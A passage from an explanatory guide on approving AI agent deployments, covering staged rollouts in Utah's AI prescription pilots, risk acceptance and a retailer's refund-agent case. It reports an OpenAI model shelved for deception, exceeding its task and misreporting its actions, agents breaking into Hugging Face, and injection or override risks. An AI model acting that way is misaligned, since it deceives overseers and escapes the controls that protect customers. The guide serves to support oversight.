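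Few deployers face this problem yet. In mid-2026, industry representatives told Reid and colleagues that organisations often had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose.

### Four possible outcomes

A decision need not be a plain yes or no.

| Outcome | When it makes sense | What the approval should state |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | The agent passes every gate and little risk remains | The owner, the approved version and an expiry date |
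| Deploy with limits | The agent passes, but some tasks or users carry too much risk | What the agent may not do, and which system prevents it |
| Trial | Tests before release cannot settle an important question | The length, the pass mark and who reviews the results |
| Refuse | The agent fails a gate, or nobody will accept the remaining risk | What would have to change |

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and kept its strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

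A trial differs from an ordinary deployment because it ends unless somebody decides to continue it. It therefore needs an end date and a pass mark, without which it is effectively an ordinary deployment that lacks full approval.

### Releasing an agent in stages

Utah is running trials of this kind in medicine. The company Nolla Health has a system that prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

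1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Its scope is narrow because the system can choose only from approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

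The stages limit how many patients a fault can affect before a physician sees it, but the samples are small. Even if the first 100 prescriptions were all correct, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. ASCO AI in Oncology also gives no pass mark for moving from one stage to the next.

Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, does set pass marks. Legion's system renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review the system's first 250 decisions before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and to agree with more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and must agree with more than 99%. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly. The system must also pass a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects, for example, suicidal thoughts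 or pregnancy.

To pass, Legion's system can have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. If it only just passed, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 3.6% after the first stage and 1.6% after the second. The second stage therefore adds evidence as well as saving physicians' time.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would have only about a 3% chance of passing Legion's first stage. The comparison is a little unfair to Nolla, but it shows why a pass mark has to suit the task, because good doctors are more likely to differ over a new treatment than over a routine renewal.

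Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, because automation bias could raise the rate without making the prescriptions any better.

### When a better model still fails

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of a refusal. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026 and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back.

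People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done.

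OpenAI in effect treated those two results as gates. The gain in ability might have made up for them in a weighted total. Gates were the right choice because a more capable agent can do more damage when it exceeds its authority and misreports its actions.

OpenAI set its own bar, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strict it was. But the company gave up a planned October launch, which suggests that the bar had some effect. A refusal to deploy doesn't have to be permanent. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models in Gray Swan's tests.

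### Who accepts the remaining risk

After a deployer has measured the residual risk, someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. The answer depends on how much the organisation is willing to lose and what it expects to gain, so testing cannot determine it.

The risk owner should accept a stated risk rather than sign a general approval such as "The finance director approves the refund agent." A useful record includes the largest plausible loss, the known faults, and the conditions and expiry date of the acceptance, since the owner might later need to defend these details.

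People can accept only the risks they have the authority to accept. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules for a pilot but not federal ones, and questioned whether Nolla's system needs approval as a medical device. The Utah Department of Commerce also says that its agreement with Legion does not waive liability if a patient is harmed.

The same applies inside a company. The retailer's finance director can accept a financial loss for the retailer, but cannot waive data protection law or consent to a privacy breach on customers' behalf. For those risks, the director needs written advice from whoever is responsible for data protection, and the controls have to meet the legal standard regardless of how much risk the director would tolerate.

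It also helps to consult people with relevant knowledge before signing an agreement. Utah's first agreement of this type, with Doctronic, covered renewals of nearly 200 common medications. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained to the state in April that it had learned of the agreement late. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that its task was to judge whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". The department may have followed its procedure correctly, but it still ended up defending the decision to the doctors whose field it affected.

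### What should not be deployed at all

Official bodies and researchers disagree about where the limit should be. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and testing methods mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. Under that advice, the refund agent could perhaps answer questions about order status but should not pay refunds.

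The refund agent failed every criterion at the first attempt, which supports this caution. A firm rule also protects deployers from their own optimism. But the agencies do not define "low-risk", and an agent that can pay £50 poses a very different risk from one that can pay £50,000. Their guide also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would never take, so the agencies seem to expect some deployers to use agents for riskier tasks.

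IMDA asks organisations to weigh the risks of each use against its benefits. It accepts that some jobs are unsuitable for agents, but considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. This approach can distinguish between a £50 refund and a £50,000 one. Its weakness is that the organisation that profits from the agent also judges the risk, while its customers may bear some of the harm. IMDA gives firmer advice in places, such as its warning against using the agent platform OpenClaw without modification in systems that handle financial transactions.

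In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object to fully autonomous agents rather than to a particular kind of task. They describe five levels of autonomy, from a model that only produces text to a "fully autonomous" agent that writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that language models make mistakes, that these compound as the system controls more of the process, and that an agent free to run any code could override human control. They accept that more autonomy can make an agent more useful, but conclude that agents under partial human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

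The refund agent is one level below the top. The model chooses which tools to use and when, but people decide which tools exist. The paper's argument therefore doesn't rule it out.

Writing code is an imperfect sign of danger, because an agent that runs code in a sealed environment may be able to do less harm than one with a single payment tool. The important part of the definition is "beyond predefined constraints". Testing can partly determine whether an agent can get beyond those constraints. Isolation sometimes fails, as it did in the incidents of summer 2026.

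A deployer can combine these positions by starting with low-risk tasks, as the agencies advise, and using IMDA's approach to decide whether the evidence justifies more risk. It should refuse any agent that can change its own limits, however useful the agent is.

### The refund agent's decision

The refund agent passes all six gates, so the retailer writes down what could still go wrong. It adds a daily limit of £3,000 on refunds that need no approval, to contain a slow fault that the alarm misses. About 90 such refunds go out on a normal day, at an average of £25, so the limit leaves £750 to spare. Once the agent reaches the limit, an employee has to approve every further refund that day.

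The assessor tests the new limit by temporarily lowering it to £100 and requesting refunds on staff orders. The payment system blocks the refund that would exceed the limit.

| Remaining risk | Largest plausible loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | £76 a day on average | At most one harmful action a day, assuming £200 each time and approvers who miss 38% |
| A sudden fault | £2,000 before staff stop it | The repeat drill |
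| A slow fault, or customers who share a working injection | About £750 on a normal day | The room left under the daily limit |
| A leak of a customer's details | No sensible price | None in the tests, and limits on records and addresses |

At £750 a day, the slow fault could reach the finance director's £3,000 limit in four days, so the weekly sampling that Utah uses would be too slow. The retailer will check 50 refunds twice a week instead. If a slow fault used up all the spare £750, at least one refund in eight would be wrong, and a sample of 50 would almost certainly include some of the wrong ones.

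The agent settles 85% of emails without a handover, which saves about 27 hours of work a day after allowing for approvals. At £15 an hour, that is worth roughly £400, while its ordinary mistakes cost at most £76. Employees also make about two known mistakes a day, and the true number may be higher because customers who get too much money rarely complain.

The finance director accepts the financial risk for six months, after written advice from the retailer's data protection lead. The decision is to deploy with limits, on these conditions:

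- The agent keeps its existing limits and the new daily one.
- An employee handles every split order until a corrected version passes the safety tests.
- The approvers face new planted errors every month, and staff repeat the shutdown drill every three months.
- The agent goes live in three stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Human review | To move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The first 1,200 emails | Prepare refunds and replies | An employee checks each one before it goes out | No harmful actions |
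| 2. The next 14 days | Pay ordinary refunds of up to £50 alone | An employee checks every refund by the next working day | At most seven harmful actions |
| 3. The rest of the six months | The same | 50 refunds, twice a week | Not applicable |

The first stage repeats the main safety test on live email, where the agent has no reason to suspect it is being tested. The second stage allows up to seven harmful actions in 14 days, the highest count that still supports a true rate below one a day after accounting for chance.

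If the agent fails a stage, the retailer fixes the cause and starts that stage again, but only once. After a second failure, the finance director has to reconsider the whole deployment.

### What reopens the decision

An approval covers the agent and the circumstances that the retailer assessed. IMDA advises organisations to return to the earlier steps of an assessment when monitoring finds an anomaly. The retailer lists the triggers for reassessment in advance so that nobody has to argue about them when something goes wrong.

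| Trigger | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| A new model, tool or instruction, or wider access | Repeats every test that the change makes out of date |
| The agent reaches the daily limit, or the samples suggest more than one harmful action a day | Returns the agent to stage 1 until staff find the cause |
| An incident or near miss, including one at another company with the same model | Checks whether the same fault could happen here, and pauses the agent if so |
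| The owner or risk owner leaves | Names a replacement, who has to accept the role and the risk again |
| A second agent joins the process | Assesses the two together |
| Many customers start using agents of their own | Repeats the safety tests on a sample of the new emails |
| A change in the law or in a supplier's contract | Reviews the affected criteria before the change takes effect |

A serious incident can justify stopping before anyone knows exactly what to change. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a major one on 28 August after new safety and security requirements were in place.

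Some changes are too gradual to trigger a review. Customers may learn which stories get refunds, or approvers may become less careful. The finance director's acceptance therefore expires after six months even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. If nobody renews it, the payment system withdraws the agent's access.
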